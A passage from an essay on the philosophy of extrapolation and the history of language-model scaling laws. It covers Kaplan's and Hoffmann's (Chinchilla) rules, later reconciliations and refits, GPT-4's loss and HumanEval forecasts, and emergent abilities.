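Developers face the same circle when they decide to train a large model based on results from small ones, and they can sometimes escape it in a similar way. In the Marin forecasts described earlier, a forecaster that had the first few measurements of the large run made much smaller errors than one that had only the smaller runs. Those measurements provide a little knowledge of the target using only a small part of the large run's compute. Steel would also want to know which measurements reveal a difference that matters, and a developer needs some understanding of training to work that out.

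Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson (2013) were less confident about mechanisms. They argued that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, may not apply outside controlled laboratory conditions, and does not rule out paradoxical effects, such as a drug that worsens the condition it treats. They also thought the extrapolator's circle remained a problem. They still concluded that mechanistic evidence, used with some care, can reduce the problem of extrapolation but not solve it.

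### Woodward on invariance

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives a way to accept a relation without knowing the process underneath. A barometer falls before a storm, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down. Hanging a heavier weight on a spring, however, does stretch it proportionally further, no matter who changes the weight or why. Woodward calls such a relation invariant under intervention, and thinks it can explain as well as predict, because people can use it to work out what would happen if they changed something. Invariance comes in degrees. The rule for the spring fails if the weight is too heavy, but it still holds for lighter weights.

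Whether a scaling law passes this test depends on how researchers obtain it. If a developer doubles the data and changes nothing else, the result is evidence about the effect of more data. A graph of loss against release date for published models is more like the barometer, because a later date does not itself lower the loss. Laboratories changed their architectures, data and training methods along with model size.

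Critics of the view point out that testing a spring with light weights does not show where it will give way, whereas an engineer who knows how metal yields can estimate the limit without breaking the spring. Woodward can answer that the engineer is relying on further invariant relations, about the parts of the metal, which someone also had to establish by intervening. If so, a mechanism helps with extrapolation because it lets us use the results of earlier tests on the parts. When nobody has done those tests, there is less reason to wait for a mechanism before relying on a relation, but also less reason to rely on it outside the tested range.

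### Van Fraassen on acceptance and belief

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that scientists can accept a theory without believing all of it. For him, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. A physicist can therefore accept a theory of electrons while remaining agnostic about whether electrons exist.

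Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen replied that scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the remaining ones to succeed. His reply explains why current theories fit the evidence used to select them, but not why they should continue to fit other evidence, which is the harder question for anyone extrapolating a scaling law.

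Van Fraassen's position is also less permissive about extrapolation than it may look. An empirically adequate theory is right about all observable events, including future ones, so anyone who believes a scaling law is empirically adequate already believes what it implies about every run anyone will ever carry out. The position removes only the need for an underlying account. A developer who accepts a scaling law in the looser sense, relying on the formula for stated purposes, can use it for the next run without any view about runs a million times larger.

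### Why a local experiment should say anything about elsewhere

Some philosophers, called Humeans, hold that laws of nature are just the best summary of everything that ever happens, and that nothing makes events follow them. Dewar and Weatherall (2026) argue in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* that if this were true, there would be little point in doing experiments.

Experimenters create situations that have not occurred before, and these can break a pattern that held in every earlier attempt. Ørsted's discovery in 1820 is one example. By his account, others had placed a compass needle at right angles to a wire, switched on a current and seen no movement. When Ørsted placed the needle parallel to the wire, it turned.

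Dewar and Weatherall then imagine a world with three types of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Paper always destroys rock, and scissor always destroys paper, but rock and scissor have never met. A physicist named Lucy prepares to bring them together, but the world ends before she can. Most people would say she missed the chance to learn something. If laws only summarise what happens, there may have been nothing for her to learn, because no event in her world settled what rock and scissor would do.

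The argument that matters most for extrapolation is that the best summary of events near the Earth during the history of science need not resemble the best summary of all events everywhere. A Humean can reply that everyone faces the problem of induction. Dewar and Weatherall answer that most people merely cannot prove that unobserved cases will be like observed ones, whereas the Humean denies that anything makes them alike. They compare the Humean to someone who believes that coin tosses are independent, and who therefore has no reason to infer from a hundred heads in a row that the coin always lands heads.

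One proposal makes two assumptions that would make sense of experiments. The first, modal exchangeability, is that the regularities in different regions are all expressions of the same system. The second, nomic robustness, is that the regularities survive small local changes, such as setting up an experiment. Neither assumption specifies a mechanism. Their support comes from experience, since physicists have found the same regularities in many places and under many conditions.

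A Humean might still object that this support is itself inductive, and Dewar and Weatherall concede that nobody can be certain of having found a law. The record for neural networks is much shorter than for physics, and people keep changing the system. Researchers have to find out whether a small model from 2020 and a large one from 2026 are expressions of the same system.

### Views formed about machine learning

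Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2022 that empirical findings about neural networks often generalise surprisingly far. He cited adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and as far as Steinhardt knew, they had affected every neural network built since, despite large changes in training methods and capabilities. He also cited the "phage group" of the mid-twentieth century, which studied viruses that infect bacteria. Much of what the group learned about genes also held for humans.

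Biology is a favourable comparison because all life shares an ancestry. One reader suggested imagining aliens who had studied only the bacterium *E. coli* and might conclude that humans, too, reproduce by splitting in two. Steinhardt had partly anticipated this, noting that some biologists at the time doubted that anything as simple as a virus could teach them much. In his view, some mechanism does make findings carry over, but people often recognise it only in hindsight. He also thought that researchers must work out which version of a finding will generalise and what might stop it. His examples are persuasive evidence that a finding can generalise widely, but he chose them because they did, so they give little idea of how often this happens.

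Philosophers of science have argued about the related question of whether scientists can use a network to understand something in the world without understanding the network. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that they can, but that their understanding is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent.

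Sullivan's simplest case is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counter sit on a board, and a counter moves to the nearest free space if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated, which shows how mild preferences could segregate a city. To show that they actually did, researchers needed evidence about where real people choose to live, and knowing more about the program would not have helped. Sullivan says much the same about Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted new diagnoses across 78 conditions more accurately than rival methods, though one of its makers admitted that they did not know how it worked. Sullivan argues that to learn why certain signs go with a disease, doctors mainly need evidence that the network has picked up real causes of the disease.

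Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that the two kinds of ignorance are hard to separate. Scientists can write down the rules of Schelling's model and reason about them, but a network's rules come from training, and nobody can state them briefly. If scientists do not know which features a network uses, they cannot tell whether its success depends on a coincidence in the data. In a well-known case, models were trained on hospital records to predict the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma were less likely to die in those records because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern would predict well on similar records but would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home.

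Sullivan could count this as link uncertainty, since the problem is how the model relates to patients. Räz and Beisbart think that finding the problem requires knowledge of the model itself. They seem right that uncertainty about the link overlaps with uncertainty about the model, although a hospital could also discover the mistake through a trial, without looking inside the network. With a scaling law, the small runs correspond to the model and the large run is the target. Sullivan's argument suggests that developers should first look for evidence that the large run will resemble the small ones. Räz and Beisbart's reply suggests that developers may not know which resemblances to look for until they understand more about how networks learn.

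Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, objects to the idea that machine learning lets data "speak for themselves", because machine learning is a form of induction and any induction needs background assumptions. Andrews cites Hume, Norton and the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning algorithm generalises better than any other on an equally weighted average over all possible problems. An algorithm does well only if its built-in assumptions suit the problems it is used on.

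DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, drew on biological theory as well as data. Its designers gave it comparisons of related sequences from different organisms, because amino acids that change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. They also gave it the known structures of similar proteins.

One could object that Andrews uses "theory" so broadly, to cover any prior conception of the subject, that nobody would deny the conclusion. Andrews replies that researchers who believe they have no theory tend to leave their assumptions unexamined, and may mistake an arbitrary modelling choice for a discovery. In work on scaling laws, such choices include the text used to measure loss, the runs left out of the fit, and the decision to fit a power law at all. Researchers can defend these choices without a mechanism, but only if they know they have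 made them.

### The test each position would set

Suppose a developer has fitted a scaling law to small training runs and wants to rely on it for a much larger one. Russo and Williamson, Steel, and Räz and Beisbart would all want to know something about the underlying process. The others could accept the extrapolation without this, though most would still want more than a close fit.

| Position | What the developer would have to show |
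|---|---|
| Goodman | A reason, other than fit, to project this formula and not another that matches the same runs |
| Forster and Sober | A better score than rival formulas after the penalty for adjustable constants, which supports forecasts only within the range of the data |
| The material theory | A fact about the text or the training process that makes larger runs follow the same curve |
| Russo and Williamson | Experiments in which size or data changes the loss, and evidence of a process connecting them |
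| Steel | Similarity between small and large models at the stages where they are most likely to differ |
| Woodward | That the relation holds when someone changes size, data or the training recipe separately, and over what range |
| Van Fraassen | Agreement with every measured loss, including later ones, whether or not any explanation is true |
| Exchangeability and robustness | The same regularity in runs by different teams under different conditions |
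| Steinhardt | That the pattern has survived earlier large changes in how networks work |
| Link uncertainty | Independent evidence that small runs represent the large one |
| Räz and Beisbart | Some knowledge of why the networks predict well, to rule out success by coincidence |
| No theory-free induction | A stated defence of the choice of data, measure and formula |

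## How the first scaling law for language models was revised

The first widely used scaling law for language models would have passed several of these tests. The researchers who found it had trained models over a huge range of sizes, varied size and data separately, and found a close fit throughout. But the rule they drew from it for using more compute was wrong. Other researchers replaced the rule two years later because of better experiments, although nobody at the time could derive either version from theory.

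Scaling laws for neural networks are older than large language models. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on 0.1% of a large training set, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, searching for the best model size at each step. In translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Most theories at the time predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, about 7 times as much with 0.35, and about 20,000 times as much with 0.07. Better architectures lowered the error but did not change the exponent, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain its value.

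### Kaplan's law

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) concentrated on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They increased one quantity at a time, such as model size or dataset size, while making sure that the others did not limit performance. They then fitted a power law with no lower limit on the loss to each set of results.

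| Quantity increased | Exponent | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% of its former value |
| Tokens of data | 0.095 | 80% |
| Computation, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 89% |

The trend for computation held over eight orders of magnitude. A 40-fold change in the ratio of the network's width to its depth changed the loss only slightly. The models also improved in parallel on books and Wikipedia articles, although they had trained on neither.

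The most important result for developers was about how to divide training computation between model size and data. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. The same amount of computation can therefore train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training computation, which leaves the data to grow as only C^0.27.

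Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss could not keep falling towards zero indefinitely, although their law implied it would. They also noticed that their equations conflicted. If data (D) grow with computation (C) as C^0.27 and the loss falls as D^(−0.095), then limited data will stop the loss from falling faster than about C^(−0.03). But the law for computation has it falling as C^(−0.05). The two curves cross at roughly 10^24 operations and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the law for computation had to fail at or before that point. Kaplan and colleagues thought the crossing was many orders of magnitude away, and conjectured that it might mark the best performance a transformer could reach.

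### Hoffmann's revision

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, noted that laboratories had been enlarging their models while training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion. To test whether this used computation well, Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million. The team used three methods to estimate how best to divide a computing budget between model size and training data.

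The training-curve method was to train each size of model for four different lengths of time and find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of computation. The best model size grew as C^0.50, where C is the amount of computation.

For its fixed-budget method, "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" used nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes at each one. At a given budget, a model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large sees too little text, so loss is lowest at a size in between. The paper estimated that size by fitting a parabola to the losses at each budget, and found that it grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

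The formula method was to fit one equation to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor on the loss, the next term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from limited training text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

The best division of a budget follows from the formula by calculus. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

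αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best size, making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by as much as the matching 1% cut in text raises the data term. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or about C^0.46 with these constants. If α and β were equal, the exponent would be 0.5.

All three estimates are close to 0.5, so Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate. The two rules differ more as the budget grows:

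| Increase in computation | Model, C^0.73 rule | Data, C^0.27 | Model, C^0.50 rule | Data, C^0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 10,000 times | 830 times | 12 times | 100 times | 100 times |

Under Kaplan's rule, the number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of about 8 with every hundredfold increase in computation, whereas under Hoffmann's it stays at about 20. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. The new rule also removes most of the conflict in Kaplan's equations. If data grow as C^0.5, the law for data allows the loss to fall as fast as C^(−0.048), which is almost the rate in the law for computation.

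Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as Gopher. They estimated that the best model for that amount of computation had 40 to 70 billion parameters, and they gave Chinchilla 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. In their formula, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.22. Chinchilla's smaller size raises the size term by about 0.03, but its extra text lowers the data term by 0.08. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a large mixed collection.

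The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a different optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, and the new optimiser alone lowered the loss in smaller trial models. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that four times as much training text is more likely to include parts of the test material. They ran a smaller experiment that was better controlled. For a budget of 10^21 operations, Kaplan's rule gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same proportions and batch size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

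Gopher's budget was 576 times larger than that one. At Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule gives about 480 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives about 70 billion, so the gap between them grows from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 7. Chinchilla's success is therefore strong evidence against Kaplan's rule, but much weaker evidence for an exponent of 0.50 in particular, because two large runs with the same budget cannot show how the best model size changes as budgets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged this, and saw signs that even smaller models might be best at very large budgets.

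### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues put much of the disagreement down to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the optimiser makes at each step. Developers usually raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the end of the run, which reduces the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had set the schedule for every run to about 130 billion tokens. When they measured the loss after fewer tokens, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule matched to that shorter length. This explanation was plausible, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the best model size.

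Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a simpler cause. Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters and computation without the embedding, the table a language model uses to turn each token in its vocabulary into a list of numbers. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but the embedding can make up most of a small one. By Pearce and Song's formula, it makes up 83% of a model with one million other parameters, 18% of one with 100 million, and under 5% of one with a billion. The largest of these models is therefore 1,000 times the size of the smallest by Kaplan's count, but only about 180 times by a full count.

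Pearce and Song then used Hoffmann's formula to simulate training runs for models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, leaving out the embeddings. The best model size in the simulated data grew as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which estimates of the formula's constants they used. So if Hoffmann's formula were exactly right, someone measuring as Kaplan did would have found a rule very close to Kaplan's. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and the same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without them.

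Kaplan and colleagues left out embeddings because doing so merged the separate curves for models with different numbers of layers into one. Choosing the measure of size that makes the pattern simplest is often good practice, but here it made the rule for dividing a compute budget look like a power law over a range where, by Pearce and Song's algebra, it was not one. Norton's warning that a straight line depends on the choice of axes applies here.

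Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar answer by experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up on two datasets, using models with 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.88 and adjusted it to 0.73 to allow for an inefficient batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters). Porian and colleagues started from the unadjusted figure.

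| Set-up | Exponent, RefinedWeb data | Exponent, OpenWebText2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The last layer turns the network's internal signals into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens in every run. For small models this was longer than the best run, so they had to train for longer than necessary to get past it. That made small models seem to need more data than they did, and the best model size seem to grow faster with the compute budget.

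Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, though Hoffmann and colleagues had thought this correction essential. The final set-up had no decay and still reproduced Hoffmann's rule. Pearce and Song also found that the choice of schedule made little difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes Kaplan's error to training runs that had not converged, but Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.5 from runs that had not converged either.

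Both reconciliations include the uncounted parameters as a cause, but they differ over how much else mattered. Pearce and Song got from 0.50 to about 0.73 using only the counting error and small models, but did not identify the warm-up problem. Porian and colleagues ran a much larger experiment but tuned their small models only at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured Hoffmann's ratio. They checked for this and thought the effect was small.

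These faults were all worst in the smallest models, so they tilted the lower end of the fitted line. The line still looked straight, and Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's set-up had an R² of at least 0.998. The close fit did not reveal the errors because they changed steadily with model size instead of scattering the points.

### Errors in the corrected law

Hoffmann's formula also had mistakes. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to 240 training runs and got different constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered these runs from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each point.

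| Constant | Hoffmann's fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 |

The difference had two causes. The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The published paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

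The narrow interval that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for the exponent from the formula method, 0.454 to 0.455, was an early warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would need about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had done fewer than 500. The published formula also implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while the other two methods gave about 20, which was also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to a slight curve in the data. After the refit, the formula also gave about 20, so a software error had caused most of the discrepancy.

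The refit changed the floor and B a great deal, but it changed predictions near the data only slightly. For a model of Chinchilla's size and training length, the original formula gives a loss of 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97, a difference that would hardly matter to a developer planning a similar run. The change in the floor matters more for estimating how good a language model could ever become. The floor rose by 0.12, and the refit puts Chinchilla only 0.16 above it.

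Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in Hoffmann's paper. Its parameter counts did not match those that a standard formula gives for the same architectures. The counts differed for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. Correcting them barely changed the fit, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20.

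They then deliberately altered the parameter counts to see which errors would break the rule. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters but kept it constant across budgets. Adding the same number of parameters to every model moved α anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48 and made the best ratio rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out embeddings is roughly this second kind of error, since it removes a larger share of the parameters from small models than from large ones. So Hoffmann's rule holds under many counting errors but is sensitive to the kind that misled Kaplan.

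Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can still rely on the rule. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they re-analysed the same runs and could not test new architectures or data. The fitting is also unsettled. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the fixed-budget method's parabolas.

### How much depends on the formula

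Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams also disagreed about the form of the law. When size and data vary together, Kaplan and colleagues used

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where N_c, D_c and the two exponents are fitted constants. This formula has no floor, and the value of extra data in it depends on the size of the model. With Kaplan's constants, going from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.066 for a model with 100 billion parameters, but by only about 0.001 for one with 100 million. In Hoffmann's formula the same change lowers the loss by about 0.054 for a model of any size. The two teams used different text and trained in different ways, so these numbers are not directly comparable. But the formulas make different assumptions about whether size and data interact, and neither team derived its assumption from an understanding of how networks learn.

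*Skaling* (2026) revives Kaplan's idea and combines it with Hoffmann's exponents. On one large set of runs, Hoffmann's formula had an R² of 0.995 and the combined one 0.998, a difference that would be invisible on most graphs. For models larger than those in the fit, the combined formula's errors were about a third as large as those of Hoffmann's formula. But for the farthest extrapolations, the two did about equally well.

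*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that researchers often leave out the details that such differences depend on. Only 28 papers described how they fitted the curve, and 19 came with analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or operations, which was one of the main problems with Kaplan's work. Most of the papers surveyed used no models above a billion parameters. Li and colleagues also found no consensus on how far beyond its data a scaling law stays accurate.

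One response is to use a more flexible formula. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a curve made of several power laws joined smoothly. With one join, or break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the error or another measure of performance and a is its limit. When x is much smaller than d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. When x is much larger than d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how sharply the exponent changes. Unlike a power law with a floor, this curve can rise before it falls again, as in double descent, or stay nearly flat and then drop suddenly, as error does on some arithmetic tasks.

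Caballero and colleagues fitted their curve and four simpler formulas to small runs, then compared how accurately each predicted the results of larger ones. Their curve was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. No other formula was the most accurate on more than 14% of the image tasks or 10% of the language tasks. This is good evidence that a single power law is too simple for many measures of performance.

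A power law with one break has six constants, compared with three for a power law with a floor, and each further break adds three. Caballero and colleagues point out that with enough breaks the curve can fit any smooth data. A break beyond the range of the data is a harder problem. If the exponent changes sharply at ten times the size of the largest run, the existing runs contain almost no information about the change. This is a realistic version of the formula that goes flat just beyond the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolations from broken power laws and similar formulas as inherently uncertain, and argues against relying on a single best curve.

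### Selected and repeated data

The scaling laws above describe models trained on a roughly random sample of text, with most of it used only once. Changing either condition can change the curve.

In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues scored training examples by difficulty and trained networks on only some of them. Examples that arrive at random increasingly repeat what the network has already learned, so each new one helps less. In a simplified model that the researchers could solve mathematically, keeping the hardest examples from an ever larger pool made the error fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, much faster than any power law. When data were scarce, keeping the easy examples worked better. Image classifiers trained on selected data also improved faster than a power law, though many of the scoring methods the researchers tried worked poorly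 on a large dataset.

This result shows that the exponent depends on how the data is chosen, as well as on the network and the task. The earlier power laws may still hold for random samples, but a developer who has fitted one to unfiltered text cannot assume that it will hold once the text is filtered. Caballero and colleagues report that their own formula extrapolates well for selected data, so developers may still be able to predict the curve after measuring it again.

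Hoffmann's formula counts repeated text as equal to new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), trained about 400 models on limited amounts of text, in some cases repeated many times. Up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and after that the benefit faded. They therefore replaced D in the formula with an effective amount of data, in which each further pass counts for less. In their fit, four passes over a text are worth as much as new text about 3.7 times as long, and no number of passes is worth more than new text about 16 times as long.

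The effects of text quality and repetition can be hard to tell apart. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek measured an exponent of 0.578 for the best model size on OpenWebText2, higher than Hoffmann's, and thought that cleaner text favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset. They suggested that DeepSeek had probably repeated the text, since the dataset is small for the amount of computation used. Training on new and repeated text of the same quality would help settle the question.

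### What survived the revision

The revisions did not overturn the smooth decline in loss, which each team found and which also held for new runs. Porian and colleagues trained a model with 901 million parameters, using more compute than any run in their fit, and its loss was in line with the predicted trend. OpenAI relied on the same kind of regularity when it forecast the loss of GPT-4. But the pattern depends partly on how well the models are tuned. In Porian's experiments, a power law with a floor predicted larger runs well only after the team had tuned the settings for each model size.

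Later work revised Kaplan's constants and dropped the assumption that the loss curve could be fitted without a floor. Fitted without one, the loss seemed to fall as roughly C^(−0.05). With a floor, the part of the loss above it falls as about C^(−0.16) or C^(−0.18). Pearce and Song showed that most of this gap also comes from Kaplan's leaving out the floor, using small models and not counting embeddings. Some of Hoffmann's constants were later revised too, and B changed fivefold.

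The rule that the best model size grows as C^0.73 has been replaced by C^0.50, which has held up well for transformers that train on mostly new text. For multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, the best size seems to grow as only C^0.35. Hoffmann's rule is also limited to getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that many developers now deliberately go far beyond 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Their goal is different, so this practice doesn't show that the rule is false.

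Theory played only a small part in this revision. Hoffmann and colleagues used statistical theory to justify splitting the loss into three terms, but the same theory suggested exponents of about 0.5 for the size and data terms, and they measured 0.34 and 0.28. Researchers overturned Kaplan's rule by training a set of larger models for several different lengths, and explained the error by recounting parameters and making controlled changes to the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues had written in 2020 that without a theory it was difficult to say when their laws could be trusted. Researchers found some of the answers without one, but only after laboratories had spent large budgets on models that were too big.

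## Predicting abilities from loss

Forecasting loss helps a developer only if lower loss improves results on tasks that people care about. That link is a separate regularity from the scaling law, and the evidence for it is weaker. Some task scores rise smoothly as loss falls, but others stay flat and then jump, or get worse before they get better. OpenAI tried to forecast both the loss and a task score when it trained GPT-4.

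### The GPT-4 forecasts

GPT-4 was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI developed training methods that behaved predictably at different sizes. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very close, though the report shows this on a graph and does not state the error.

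OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a test in which a model writes Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For groups of problems, OpenAI found that

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. If k were 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left-hand side, and problems with a pass rate of 10% would reach about 32%.

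OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. The smaller models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

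This is good evidence that some abilities are predictable a long way ahead. But the method works only for problems that every model in the fit can sometimes solve, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI hypothesised that the formula holds for every problem in the test, but it could not check this for problems that small models never solve, where a forecast would be most informative.

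On another task, Hindsight Neglect, GPT-4 reversed an earlier trend. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. It first sees worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It then gets a bet whose outcome goes against the odds, such as a winning bet that had a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $10. Taking that bet was a mistake, but a model that judges bets by their outcomes will answer that it was right.

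Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, a pattern that researchers call inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that this may happen when a wrong answer is a more probable continuation of the text than the right one, so larger and more confident models choose it consistently. A forecaster who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

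### Why a forecast made in advance counts for more

A formula that fits a set of results is more convincing if someone wrote it down before seeing them, even though the fit is the same either way. Researchers who already know the results can try other formulas, drop runs that look faulty or switch to a measure that gives a smoother curve, often with good intentions. A forecaster who has already committed to a number can't do any of this, so a match is less likely to come from such choices.

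A match is also stronger evidence if a wrong formula would probably have made a wrong prediction. Uranus's distance from the Sun only weakly supported the Titius–Bode rule because a chance match was fairly likely. Predicting GPT-4's loss was a harder test, since rival formulas that agree on small runs can differ by more than a factor of two after a 10,000-fold extrapolation.

Advance forecasts can still mislead if people publish only the successful ones. OpenAI's report presented the GPT-4 forecasts together with the outcomes, so readers have to trust the company about when it made them and whether it made any others. The Marin project records its forecasts first. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a forecast, made before the run started, that a model with 129 billion parameters would reach a loss of 2.252. The final loss was lower, which is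 good for people who want to use the model but is still an error in the forecast.

Loss forecasts also work for data very unlike text. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a scaling law for models of jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. The researchers fitted the law to small runs, then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The forecast errors averaged 0.26%, and the largest was 0.66%.

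### Abilities that appear abruptly

A year before the GPT-4 report, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases that seemed impossible to forecast this way in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models' scores stayed close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then jumped. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped similarly at about 10^23. On MMLU, the exam-style test used to compare Chinchilla with Gopher, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

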